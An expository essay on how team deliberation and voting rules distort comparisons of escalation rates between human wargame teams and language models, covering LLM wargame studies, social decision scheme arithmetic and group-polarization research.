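# Team deliberation and single decision-makers in comparisons of human and language-model wargame play

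## Who decides in a human crisis game and who decides in a model run

In a crisis wargame, people play a state's leaders during an international crisis and decide what the state does next. Militaries and policy-makers have relied on wargames for a century, especially since the start of the Cold War (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, *Next-generation wargames*, 2018). Political scientists have taken them up more recently to study events too rare to observe. In the last few years, researchers have also had large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that answer a written prompt with text, play these games. Some have concluded that models escalate crises more readily than people do.

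In comparisons of human and language-model wargame play, the human players have mostly worked in teams and talked before deciding. The models have mostly decided alone, or have written out an imaginary team's conversation and then decided on the team's behalf. A gap between human and model play may therefore come from differences between models and people, or from the effect of group discussion on the human players' decisions.

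### The parts of a game and what researchers count

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, explain how political scientists can use wargames as a research method. They define a wargame as having human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that bind them, and outcomes that follow from their choices, a definition Tecott (2022) quotes in *Article Review 157*. By this definition, a run in which language models fill every seat is a computer simulation, not a wargame. Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has since conceded in an interview with the institution that the definition fits historical games badly, because many of them were officials around a table discussing a crisis.

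A crisis game has the same basic parts whether people or models play it. The players read a scenario that describes the states, their forces and what has just gone wrong, and then take roles. They choose actions from a printed menu or describe them in their own words, and somebody records their choices. Some games also have adjudicators, who decide what each move leads to. Schneider recalls that stenographers took verbatim notes in the games of the 1960s, while most later games have left only a polished summary that gives the decision but not the argument behind it.

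Researchers use the record to compute an escalation rate, which is the share of games, or of decisions, in which a player chooses an action they class as escalatory. The two versions can differ greatly for the same play. A player who makes ten decisions in every game and fires one missile in each game has an escalation rate of 100% counted by game and 10% counted by decision. Some researchers prefer an aggressiveness score, which is the number of aggressive actions a player chose minus the number of de-escalatory ones. With either measure, a model's result is hard to interpret without a human baseline, meaning results from human players to compare it with.

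### How people play

Schneider's International Crisis Wargame is a good example of the usual human format. She and her colleagues ran it over three years to find out how weaknesses in the computer systems that control nuclear weapons affect a crisis. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results. The 580 players, who included officials, officers, people from industry and students, formed about 115 teams. Schneider says in her interview that teams had four to six members, while the archive record (Schneider, *International Crisis Stability War Game*) gives three to five; the totals average about five. Only one side has players, the two moves are separate, and nobody adjudicates. The 580 people therefore produce only about 115 decisions on each move, which is part of why human baselines are small and expensive.

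The players act as a national security council, the ministers and advisers who meet in a crisis. In the instructions for one such game from the Hoover Institution (2023), each team has an Executive, a defence minister, a foreign minister, an economic adviser and a military commander, plus a national security adviser if there is a sixth player. The players decide among themselves who takes which role. The team then writes out its overall plan, its course of action and the end state it wants, and picks matching responses from a list. It does the same for a military plan and selects its nuclear orders. The listed choices are easier for researchers to count than the written plans.

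A team with an Executive has someone who can plausibly settle an argument. In other games, no player has that role. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the Stanford comparison of experts and models, human teams advised a President whose decisions the designers had scripted. Some older games had two levels of players. In the Sigma games of 1964, which rehearsed the American war in Vietnam, a group of generals, colonels and senior civilians met daily for two weeks and made recommendations to a smaller group of principals, who met less often and included the Air Force chief of staff, the national security adviser and the director of the CIA.

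These arrangements matter because they use different decision rules, which are ways of turning the members' preferences into one choice. Suppose five advisers must choose between a blockade and a missile strike, and three of them favour the strike. A majority vote produces a strike, but a rule that requires unanimous consent for a strike produces a blockade. A leader who decides after hearing advice may choose either, depending on who the leader is. With more options, the team might also rank them by severity and take the median of its members' choices. The team's recorded escalation can therefore change with the decision rule even when its members and their preferences stay the same. A researcher can also apply such a rule to the separate answers of people who never met, who then form a nominal team.

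In team play, several people discuss the situation and return one decision. In solo play, one person or one model call decides without discussion. Human solo play is uncommon in this literature. One example is SIGNAL, a board game that later went online, in which three players each represent a hypothetical country. *Calling Gamers*, in Sandia Lab News, describes it as a new experimental kind of wargame. Each player tries to keep their territory whole while amassing more resources and infrastructure than the others, according to the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019). *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) reports on this kind of experimental play at the nuclear threshold. SIGNAL's players can signal their intentions to rivals, but they have no one on their own side who can object to a decision.

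Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors count interaction between participants among the things that make wargames resemble real decision-making more closely than surveys do, which gives designers a reason to use teams. They also acknowledge, and Tecott stresses, that the choices that immerse players in a game tend to make it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor, including discussion. The deliberation effect is the escalation rate in team play minus the rate in solo play, for the same kind of player and the same scenario. Comparing SIGNAL with the International Crisis Wargame does not measure it, because the two games differ in their scenarios, rules and menus of options as well as in how many people make each decision.

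### How models play

A researcher can have a language model play in three ways. The simplest is solo play, in which one call to the model, with the scenario and the menu of options in the prompt, decides for a whole state. In a simulated discussion, which Lamparth and colleagues used for their comparison, one model writes the lines of every team member and then gives the team's decision. In a multi-agent discussion, separate instances of a model, each with its own role, exchange messages before a joint decision, and this is the only method in which a participant has to respond to words that another participant wrote.

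Messages between states can make a model run look more like a committee than it is. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) placed eight "nation agents", all running on the same model, in one simulated world where they could message each other privately or publicly. Each nation had only one agent, so there was no discussion within it. The prompt described the agent as a decision-maker in a military and foreign-policy role. The simulation ran for 14 turns of one simulated day each. On every turn, a single model call produced under 250 words of private reasoning and then a list of actions. The agent could choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack, with a limit of three per turn besides messages. Another model summarised the consequences for all the nations.

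Rivera and colleagues measured escalation in two ways. Their escalation score gives each action a weight of −2 for de-escalation, 0 for the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence or 60 for nuclear use. They add up each nation's weights for the turn and average the totals over the eight nations. Thirty de-escalatory acts therefore offset one nuclear strike. The agents never saw the weights. Rivera and colleagues also reported the share of all actions in each category, which gives an escalation rate per decision.

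The study ran five models ten times each in three scenarios: a neutral one, one that opened with an invasion and one that opened with a cyberattack. All five models escalated at the outset, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the 14 turns in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, the escalation score for GPT-3.5, the most escalatory of the models with safety training, rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21% of its actions in the neutral scenario, an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per run. That makes about twelve nuclear actions over ten runs, but the published averages don't show whether they occurred in one run, all ten or some number in between. A raw version of GPT-4, without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. These models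 date from 2023 and their results are now out of date, but the study's design has lasted.

Rivera and colleagues compare their models with people only in passing. They remark that so little de-escalation is unusual compared with humans in similar wargames and real situations, who tend to be more cautious, and they cite earlier work by Schneider, one of their co-authors. But no human team played their game. Insofar as the remark rests on wargames of the kind Schneider runs, it compares single model calls in one game with teams of about five people in another. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the same researchers' Stanford HAI brief for policy-makers, urges caution about handing such decisions to models. The models' behaviour alone can support that advice, but a claim that people would have done better in the same roles would require having people play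 the same game.

In the more recent example, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers with roughly Cold War arsenals. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The options formed a ladder of 30 steps, described only in words, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

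Here too, one model decides for each state. The prompt's profile of one leader, President Alpha, describes a man who values consultation with advisers, but he has none to consult. Payne notes that the models wrote some 780,000 words of reasoning, about three times the 260,000 words of recorded deliberations by Kennedy's Executive Committee, the group that advised him through the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The comparison gives a fair idea of the volume but is less apt for the kind of deliberation, since the committee's words came from people arguing with each other.

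Payne recorded how far play escalated. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller battlefield sort, in 95% of games, and about three-quarters of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a built-in accident rule that sometimes replaces a player's action with a more severe one. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his account for general readers, Payne calls this perhaps the most alarming result.

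The 95% figure counts games in which at least one side used nuclear weapons. Payne gives rates of 86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. Each model occupied fourteen seats (twelve against rivals and two against itself), so these rates correspond to 12, 11 and 9 seats. The rate of tactical nuclear use per seat is therefore 32 of 42, or 76%. A human team in a one-sided game such as Schneider's fills one seat, so its results are better compared with the 76%.

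Payne had no human team or single human play the game, so we don't know whether people would have done the same as the models. His rules give some reason to think they might have. Territory moves toward whichever side took the more severe action, in proportion to the difference, and enough territory wins outright, so any player who wants to win, human or model, has a motive to escalate. The scenario also matters a lot. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, though the deadline games also had different stories. Payne grants that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and he says that simulations of this kind are useful only after calibration against known patterns of human reasoning. For a human comparison he uses history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but governments made those decisions with cabinets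 and committees, under stakes that no game reproduces.

### What a group can do to a choice

Discussion can change a decision in several ways. One is group polarization, the tendency of a group's average view to move further in the direction it already leaned after members discuss it. For example, friends who mildly prefer the more expensive of two restaurants may strongly prefer it after talking for ten minutes.

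Risky shift is a form of group polarization in which a group chooses more risk than its members chose alone. For example, hikers who are each inclined to climb for another hour in doubtful weather might talk it over and decide to go all the way to the summit.

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the poor decisions a cohesive group makes when it puts agreement ahead of weighing alternatives. For example, a school board of old friends may approve a bad building contract because nobody wants to ask for a second quote.

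When a human team plays a crisis game, any effect of its deliberation is already part of the human baseline. A single model call involves no team deliberation, so some of the difference between a model's escalation rate and a team's may come from that deliberation.

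## How comparing a lone model with a human team distorts the measured gap

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Suppose a study reports that a model playing alone escalated in 50% of its games and that human teams escalated in 35% of theirs. Separating the difference between models and people from the effect of team play takes a third number, the escalation rate of similar people who each decide alone. Adding that number and subtracting it again leaves the 15-point gap unchanged and gives

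> (model solo − human team) = (model solo − human solo) − (human team − human solo)

The difference between model solo and human solo compares one model call with one person. The last bracket is the human deliberation effect.

Suppose a paper reports that a lone model escalates 50% of the time and human teams escalate 35% of the time. If people deciding alone escalate 45% of the time, discussion lowered the human rate by 10 points, and the model is 5 points more aggressive than a person. If they escalate 55% of the time, discussion lowered the rate by 20 points, and the model is 5 points less aggressive than a person. Readers can't tell which is true without the rate for people deciding alone.

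An obvious remedy is to give the model a team too, through simulated or multi-agent discussion. The gap then becomes

> (model team − human team) = (model solo − human solo) + (model deliberation effect − human deliberation effect)

Comparing a team of models with a team of people still misstates the gap between a single model and a single person, unless discussion shifts both by the same amount in the same direction. The error equals the difference between the two shifts. Suppose discussion lowers the human rate of aggressive choices by 10 points and raises the model's by 10. Comparing teams with teams then overstates the model's aggression relative to people by 20 points, while comparing a lone model with a human team overstates it by 10.

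Few wargame studies have measured the rate for humans playing alone, so we usually have to estimate the effect of deliberation from theory or from other tasks. Part of that effect can be explained without psychology.

### What a voting rule does by itself

Take five advisers, each of whom would escalate with probability 0.30 if deciding alone. They don't talk. They vote, and the majority wins.

The chance that three particular advisers vote to escalate and the other two vote against is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 1.323%. There are ten ways to pick which three, so the chance of exactly three votes is 13.23%. For any team of n members who each escalate with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k votes:

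> P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

If five advisers each vote independently to escalate 30% of the time, and the majority decides, three votes to escalate come up 13.23% of the time, four votes 2.84%, and five votes 0.24%. The team therefore escalates 16.3% of the time, nearly half the individual rate, even though no adviser has been persuaded or become less willing to escalate.

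Other rules give very different rates for the same five people:

| How the team decides | Each member escalates 30% of the time | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 16.3% | 50% | 83.7% |
| A leader picked at random | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Escalate only if all five agree | 0.24% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| Escalate if any one member wants to | 83.2% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| Even odds whenever members disagree | 41.7% | 50% | 58.3% |

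A model that escalates 30% of the time, the same rate as each adviser, looks 14 points too aggressive when compared with these teams under majority rule. If the model and the advisers all escalate 70% of the time, the model looks 14 points too mild. Under majority rule, the distortion peaks at just under 15 points, when individuals escalate about 24% or 76% of the time, and is zero at 50%. The 30% model looks 30 points too aggressive against teams that require unanimity, and 53 points too mild against teams that escalate if any one member advocates it.

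Team size also affects how often a majority vote leads to escalation. If each member independently votes to escalate 30% of the time, a team of three escalates 21.6% of the time and a team of eleven 7.8%. Even-numbered teams also need a rule for ties. A team of six splits three to three 18.5% of the time, so it escalates 7.0% of the time if ties go to restraint and 25.6% if they go to escalation. Both points apply to the Stanford comparison, where Lamparth and colleagues simulated teams of six while their human teams averaged about four and a half members.

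Letting a randomly chosen leader decide is the only rule in the table that always keeps the team rate equal to the individual rate, but real games don't pick leaders at random. In the Hoover format, players choose their own roles. If hawkish players tend to choose the Executive role, the team rate moves toward the hawks' rate, even if the average player is cautious.

### Social decision schemes

Davis (1973), in *Group decision and social interaction*, generalized this arithmetic as social decision scheme theory. The theory predicts how often groups will reach each decision from the members' preferences before discussion and a hypothesis about how their interaction affects those preferences. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (2023) lists the theory's four elements: the individual preferences, their distribution within a given group, the decision scheme, and the group's choice.

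A team of five choosing between escalation and restraint can start from any of six splits, from 5–0 to 0–5. The binomial formula gives the probability of each split, and these six probabilities form a row, π. The decision scheme is a table, D, with a row for each split and a column for each choice. Each entry is the probability that a team starting from that split ends with that choice. Under majority rule, the row for a 3–2 split in favour of escalation has 1 under escalation and 0 under restraint. If a randomly chosen member decides as leader, the entries are 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying π by D gives the distribution of team decisions, P = πD.

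D covers more than the official voting rule. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, stress that it sums up everything that changes when a group handles a problem instead of one person, including who speaks, what members remember and who gives way. A team with a formal leader may therefore follow a majority scheme in practice if the leader usually goes along with most of the advisers.

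Kerr and colleagues asked whether groups are more or less biased than individuals. They found fewer than 30 studies that had compared the two directly. These covered 15 kinds of bias, seven of which had only one study each. Discussion exaggerated individual bias more often than it reduced it or left it unchanged, but exaggeration was not the dominant result. They then worked out how four types of decision scheme would affect individual judgments.

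In a majority scheme, large factions win more often than their share of the group would suggest, which pushes the group's rate away from 50%. In the 1992 American presidential election, for example, a 6-point lead among voters became a 37-point lead in the electoral college because nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate with the most votes. In a proportional scheme, a faction's chance of winning equals its share, so groups reproduce the individual rate exactly, as with the random leader. In an equiprobability scheme, every option with at least one advocate is equally likely to win, and rates move toward 50%. In an asymmetric scheme, one side needs less support than the other to win. In a strongly asymmetric example with 11 jurors, a lone juror who favours acquittal almost always loses, but two who favour it prevail 77% of the time.

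The majority scheme is the best default for a crisis team. Kerr and colleagues report that it has the widest empirical support, especially for tasks where no member can demonstrate the right answer, which they say include foreign policy decisions. It doesn't always predict the outcome when a group starts evenly divided. Large initial majorities on criminal juries nearly always win, but evenly divided juries are about four times as likely to acquit as to convict, because the law tells jurors to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. Shared norms might also bias a crisis team, toward restraint if its members all think it wrong to fire first, or away from it if they all fear looking weak. Estimating the team's decision scheme, D, directly would measure such a bias, but Kerr and colleagues calculate that this would take at least 3,120 participants for 12-person juries in two conditions.

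Their measure of relative bias, B − b, resembles the deliberation effect, but B and b are the distances of group and individual judgments from a standard of unbiased judgment. The deliberation effect is the difference between two rates and uses no such standard, and Lamparth and colleagues designed their game to have no best choice. A negative deliberation effect means that teams escalated less, which may or may not have been wise.

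Majority rule helps a group when most members are right and hurts it when most are wrong. *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* reports experiments on how people and groups use evidence to judge probabilities, and the results fit this pattern. Majority rule pooled the members' information effectively on some problems but did not reduce individual bias on the hardest ones.

### When the rule changes the effect of the scenario

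Many wargames compare two versions of a scenario to see whether a detail matters, and a team's decision rule also distorts that comparison. Suppose a provocation raises individual escalation from 45% to 55%. Teams of five that decide by majority vote go from 40.7% to 59.3%, so a 10-point effect becomes almost 19 points. If the provocation instead raises individual escalation from 5% to 15%, the teams go from 0.1% to 2.7%, and the 10-point effect shrinks to less than 3 points. Kerr and colleagues use these two pairs of rates to make the point about juries. A researcher who compares human teams with solo models could conclude that people react more strongly to the provocation than models do, or less strongly, even though each person reacts exactly as the model does.

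Deliberation can reduce a group's bias without improving its reasoning. In a 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller, mock jurors rated a defendant as guiltier if his own lawyer behaved obnoxiously than if the prosecutor did. After ten minutes of deliberation in juries of 12, that bias disappeared. Kaplan argued that jurors know they should ignore a lawyer's manners, so their discussion concentrates on the evidence. Kerr and colleagues show that the same result is predicted if the majority's view simply prevails, because the cases were lopsided and the jurors' views were already near one end of the scale.

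The way a group settles disagreement can also depend on the scenario. McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987) asked groups of three to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the choice was described as a gain, a single cautious member prevailed over two risk-takers in five of six groups. When it was described as a loss, a single risk-taker prevailed over two cautious members in six of eight. No fixed majority rule produces that pattern. Groups that talked through a computer network instead of face to face showed little sign of it. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the description of a crisis can change which minority wins an argument, and that the medium of discussion can matter too. This is a reason to measure the effect of deliberation separately in each version of a wargame scenario.

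### Votes among samples of one model

A researcher can also send a model the same prompt five times and take the majority answer. The five answers are independent draws, so the binomial formula applies at least as well as it does to people. Majority voting lowers a 30% escalation rate to 16.3% and raises a 98% rate to 99.99%, so it barely changes the results of a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

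To predict what a vote would do, a researcher needs the escalation rate for each prompt, not only the average. A model that escalates 30% of the time in every scenario has the same average rate as one that always escalates in three scenarios out of ten and never in the other seven. Voting within each scenario lowers the first model's rate to 16.3% and leaves the second's at 30%. GPT-5.2 was close to the second kind in Payne's tournament, where its nuclear use depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline.

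The formula assumes that human teams form at random. If each team consists of colleagues who think alike, the vote changes little, and majority teams escalate close to 30% of the time instead of 16.3%. The 14-point distortion therefore applies to randomly mixed teams and is smaller for like-minded ones.

The formula also assumes that a member votes the same way whatever the rule is. *RoundTable* (2024), a study of voting rules in groups of model agents, points out that knowing which rule applies can influence how agents act. The same is plausible for people. An adviser who knows that a single objection will block a strike can safely vote for it to look tough. The study also found that majority voting often failed because its strict acceptance criteria hindered decisions. Human groups can also deadlock. In a mock-jury experiment by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990), 17 of the 29 juries that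 started evenly split reached no verdict. A crisis team that can't agree usually leaves things as they are, so a researcher who records deadlock as restraint will report a lower escalation rate than one who drops the deadlocked teams.

### Counting decisions and not people

Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, but the experts played in 48 teams, and each team handed in one set of answers per move. For any question about what people decided, the sample is 48. The usual approximate 95% interval around a rate p from n independent decisions is

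> p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points for 48 team decisions. Counting each of the 214 players as a separate decision-maker would give about ±7 points, half the true uncertainty. For the 80 simulated games that Lamparth and colleagues ran with each model set-up, the margin is about ±11 points.

Whether a researcher counts players or teams can determine whether a gap between humans and models is statistically significant. Near a rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 48 team decisions and 80 model games is about ±18 points. Counting the 214 individual players instead narrows it to about ±13, so a 14-point gap would be significant only if the researcher counted players. A majority vote within teams can by itself produce a gap of almost that size.

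Kerr and colleagues warn that with groups of r members, the group-level sample is only 1/r as large as the individual one, so a real effect can go undetected in groups and make them look insensitive to it. In the Stanford game, the quality of the crew's training had no detectable effect on human teams but did affect GPT-3.5. If the 48 teams were divided evenly between the two levels of training, with 24 at each, then near a rate of 50% a difference of up to about 28 percentage points would have been indistinguishable from noise. The human teams may therefore have ignored the training or responded to it as much as GPT-3.5 did.

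Researchers can recover some of the lost information by asking each player for a private answer. If 214 players answer before any discussion, their answers are independent and count as 214. Answers given afterwards resemble those of teammates, so the standard correction divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates' answers. With teams of about 4.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the 214 answers are equivalent to about 78 independent ones.

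Model studies can also overstate their precision. For a rate of 50%, the margin of error is about ±21 percentage points if the sample is the 21 games in Payne's tournament, and about ±5 if it is the 329 turns. The right margin for a per-turn rate lies somewhere between the two, because what happens on one turn, such as a nuclear threat, affects the next. Researchers can also shrink the interval toward zero by running more games, but it covers only the randomness in that model's answers to those prompts. A different model or a reworded briefing could produce a rate well outside it. The interval for 48 teams of experts reflects differences between actual people, and it applies to the officials the study is about if the experts resemble them.

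### When the outcome is a list of actions

The outcomes discussed so far have been yes or no, but in many games players pick as many actions as they like from a menu, and researchers count the actions chosen. A committee can then become more aggressive by including every member's favourite measure, which it can't do when voting on a single action.

The way a team combines its members' choices can change its measured aggressiveness even when their preferences stay the same. On the Stanford menu for the second move, players could select all the responses that applied from 14 entries. Lamparth and colleagues class 12 of these as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo through deterrence, and only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory. Suppose an adviser has no preference for force and ticks each entry with probability 0.30. The expected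 aggressiveness score is 12 × 0.30 minus 2 × 0.30, or 3.0. If five such advisers choose independently and submit every entry that any of them ticked, each entry has an 83.2% chance of appearing, and the expected score rises to 8.3. If they submit only the entries ticked by a majority, the expected score is only 1.6.

A longer list of chosen actions therefore raises the score on this menu even if the extra actions are random. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is subjective and say they use it only to compare players. That corrects for a menu that is equally harsh on everyone, but not for players who choose different numbers of actions. They also say that they norm the score by all actions. Dividing by the number of actions on the menu would not fix the problem, but dividing by the number a team chose would remove most of it, because the random adviser and the random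 committee would then have the same expected share of aggressive choices.

When Lamparth and colleagues had models write out a team's dialogue before answering, all three models chose more actions than when they answered directly, which moved them further from the number that human teams chose. Yet the aggressiveness scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved closer to the human score, while GPT-4o's tended to rise above it. The human teams had also talked but chose fewer actions, which suggests that real discussion removed actions, or at least added fewer than simulated discussion did. Reporting the number of actions and the rate of each action alongside the score would let a reader see whether a team had become more willing to use force or had only selected more actions.

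## The view that discussion pushes human teams toward extremes

A voting rule can change how often a team escalates without changing any member's opinion. Social psychologists have argued since the 1960s that discussion changes those opinions too.

In its strongest form, the argument is that people who lean toward force talk each other further toward it, so teams escalate more than their members would have alone. A researcher who compares a lone model with those teams would then mistake an effect of discussion for individual people's readiness to escalate, and a model that escalates more than the average person could seem normal. Support for this view comes from experiments that measured people both alone and in groups.

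### From risky shift to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He gave male students of industrial management short stories in which someone must choose between a safe course and a riskier one with a better payoff. In one, an engineer with a secure job considers joining a new firm that may fail. The students gave the lowest chance of success at which they would advise taking the risk, so a lower number meant a riskier answer. They answered alone, then discussed each story in groups and agreed on an answer. The groups' answers were riskier than the average of their members' earlier ones.

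Future managers may have wanted to look bold in front of each other, so Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, put 12 such stories to students with no special reason to prize risk. Groups of men and groups of women both shifted toward risk, and the members' private answers after the discussion were also riskier. David Myers, in the *Group Influence* chapter of his social psychology textbook, writes that researchers have repeated Stoner's finding in a dozen nations and calls the shift small but reliable.

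The stories cost the students nothing if they chose badly. To find out whether the shift survives real stakes, Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1963), in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, had 336 undergraduates bet on exam questions. Three strangers of the same sex sat at a table, tried some sample questions and then chose, each alone, how hard a question to attempt for money. The scale had nine levels, from questions that 10% of test-takers had failed, worth 17 cents, to questions that 90% had failed, worth $1.50. The prizes kept the average winnings at about 15 cents on every level, so a harder question meant more risk for no more expected money. After five such choices, the students made five more under one of five arrangements. The men's average choice moved as follows:

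| Who chose the difficulty | Who answered the question | Change in risk level, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Each man alone | Each man, for his own prize | +2.4 |
| The three together | Each man, for his own prize | +5.6 |
| Each man alone | One man, drawn by chance, for all three | −1.6 |
| The three together | One man, drawn by chance, for all three | +9.4 |
| The three together | One man, picked by the group, for all three | +12.5 |

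When each man played for his own prize, discussion added 3.2 points to the risk he took, about a third of one step on the scale. That result is weak, since it is significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test but would not be in the more usual two-tailed test. When one man would answer for all three, they took 11 points more risk choosing together than choosing alone. Responsibility for others made men more cautious if they chose privately and much bolder if they chose as a group. A wargame player decides on behalf of a whole state, so the 11-point difference may be the better guide to the effect of discussion in a crisis game.

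The women in the experiment hardly shifted, except when the group picked its own representative. After seeing the results, Wallach and colleagues suggested that money and intellectual achievement motivated women less than men. They also acknowledge a flaw in the payoffs. Each question had five possible answers, so a pure guess succeeded 20% of the time, and guessing on the hardest question was worth 30 cents on average, twice the intended value. They report that no group raised this in discussion.

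Bem, Wallach and Kogan (1963), in *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences*, then studied decisions that carried a risk of physical pain. They told 126 male students that they might later take part in experiments with odours, sounds or gases that gave some people nausea, headaches or stomach cramps. For each of six experiments, a student could refuse the exposure or choose a version with a 10% to 90% chance of side effects. The extra pay rose from $2.80 at the lowest risk to $25 at the highest, but only students who escaped the side effects would receive it. A riskier choice therefore raised the chance of pain but left the average extra pay at about $2.50. Nobody was exposed, but the students believed that they might be.

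Of the 18 groups that discussed the choices, 16 chose more risk than their members had chosen alone, by a little over 5 points on average. Eighteen coin flips would give 16 or more heads less than once in a thousand tries. The members' private choices afterwards also stayed riskier than their original ones, so they had not simply gone along with the group. Asking players for their own views at the end of a team game therefore doesn't recover a solo baseline, because the discussion has already changed those views.

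Asking players for private answers before a discussion can also distort the comparison. Bem and colleagues told another set of students that they would have to discuss their choices and agree on them, but collected their answers before any discussion. These students became more cautious, by about as much as real discussion made others bolder, which left the two groups about 10 points apart. Wargame players who know that a team discussion comes next may similarly give unusually cautious private answers, which would make the effect of deliberation look larger than it is. Bem and colleagues avoided this problem in their discussion groups by collecting the first answers before they mentioned a group decision.

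In other experiments, groups became more cautious than their members on some of the choices. Macmillan's textbook account, *Group Decision Making*, describes the explanation researchers reached, that discussion among like-minded people exaggerates whatever leaning they start with. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in opinions that involved no gamble. French students who discussed President de Gaulle, whom they already liked, came to like him more, and those who discussed Americans, whom they viewed unfavourably, became more negative. Psychologists began to treat risky shift as one case of group polarization.

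Polarization also explains the results of the two experiments with real stakes. Before discussion, the men who bet on exam questions chose an average risk level of 69.7%, and the men who faced side effects chose 65.5%. Both averages were on the risky half of the scale, where polarization and a general tendency of groups to take risks both predict a shift toward more risk. The two explanations predict different shifts only for groups that start out cautious, and those groups tend to become more cautious, as polarization predicts.

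The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry makes the more careful claim that the average of the group's opinions reliably shifts. The Macmillan account goes further and says that a group takes a more extreme position than any of its members held at first. Suppose three advisers rate a proposed strike at +1, +2 and +3 on a scale from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour), and all settle on +2.5 after talking. The group has polarized, since its average rose from 2 to 2.5, but its most hawkish member now supports the strike less than before.

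### What moves people when they talk

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations, and each makes a different prediction about wargame teams.

One explanation for the shift toward extremes is that people hear persuasive arguments they had not thought of. The members of a group that leans toward firmness will together know more arguments for firmness than against it. Suppose three advisers each know two arguments for standing firm that the others don't, and all three know the same single argument for a concession. Each begins with two arguments for firmness and one for a concession. After they share their arguments, each has six for firmness and one for a concession, and all three are more confident even though nobody has misled anyone. This explanation predicts a large shift when members hold different information and little or none when they all know the same things. It also predicts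 that the shift will occur through any medium that carries arguments, including anonymous typed messages.

In the social comparison account, members shift because they learn each other's positions. People like to think they hold the admired view a little more firmly than their peers do. An officer who thinks of himself as resolute discovers that his colleagues are just as resolute, so he takes a firmer position to stay ahead of them. If this is what happens, learning where others stand should be enough to shift people, even if nobody gives a reason.

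Bem and colleagues believed they had ruled out a version of this idea. They told some students that the experimenter would disclose everyone's choices, expecting them to choose more risk if boldness was admirable, and found no shift. But these students chose before seeing the others' choices. The result is evidence against the explanation that people want to look bold in public, but it doesn't show whether they would have shifted after learning that others were bolder than they had thought.

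Wallach and colleagues favoured diffusion of responsibility, the explanation that people take more risk together because they share the blame if things go wrong. It fits their exam-question results well, since a man who failed a question the whole group had chosen could tell himself the decision was not his alone. But it always predicts a shift toward risk, so it can't account for groups that become more cautious, and it doesn't apply to opinions of de Gaulle. In a thesis on the hypothesis, Runyan called the earlier evidence for it equivocal.

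Researchers can separate the effects of arguments and comparison by controlling what members learn from each other. In one design, members of some groups see each other's positions without discussing them, members of others exchange arguments without revealing their positions, and the rest do both. In 1986 Daniel Isenberg pooled experiments on the two explanations and concluded that both contribute, and that persuasive arguments usually have the larger effect. Responsibility may still add to the shift in decisions with consequences, such as the exam-question bets, even if it isn't the general cause of polarization.

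Part of the shift toward extremes may not depend on influence from others. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, proposed that people become more extreme partly because discussion makes them repeat their own views, and two studies supported the idea. A defence minister who explains three times why the fleet should sail may become more convinced that it should. If so, people who argue a position aloud several times before deciding alone would show part of the effect, and a solo condition in which people think aloud would be a different baseline from one in which they only select an answer.

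The terms in which a group discusses a policy can also favour one side. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) distinguishes the policy a group must settle from the quantity its members argue about, such as the likelihood of an outcome. Suppose three staff officers want to send 2, 5 and 8 battalions to a border, and they argue about how likely each deployment is to make the rival back down. They put the chances at 40%, 70% and 80% respectively. The officers who want 5 and 8 battalions differ by only 10 points, while those who want 2 and 5 differ by 30. The two who want more troops therefore seem to nearly agree, form a majority and settle on 6 or 7, above the average of 5. This happens whenever the quantity under discussion rises more slowly as the policy becomes more extreme. In wargames, teams often debate a response in terms of its chance of success, so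 the briefing's wording could make a large deployment easier to agree on than a small one.

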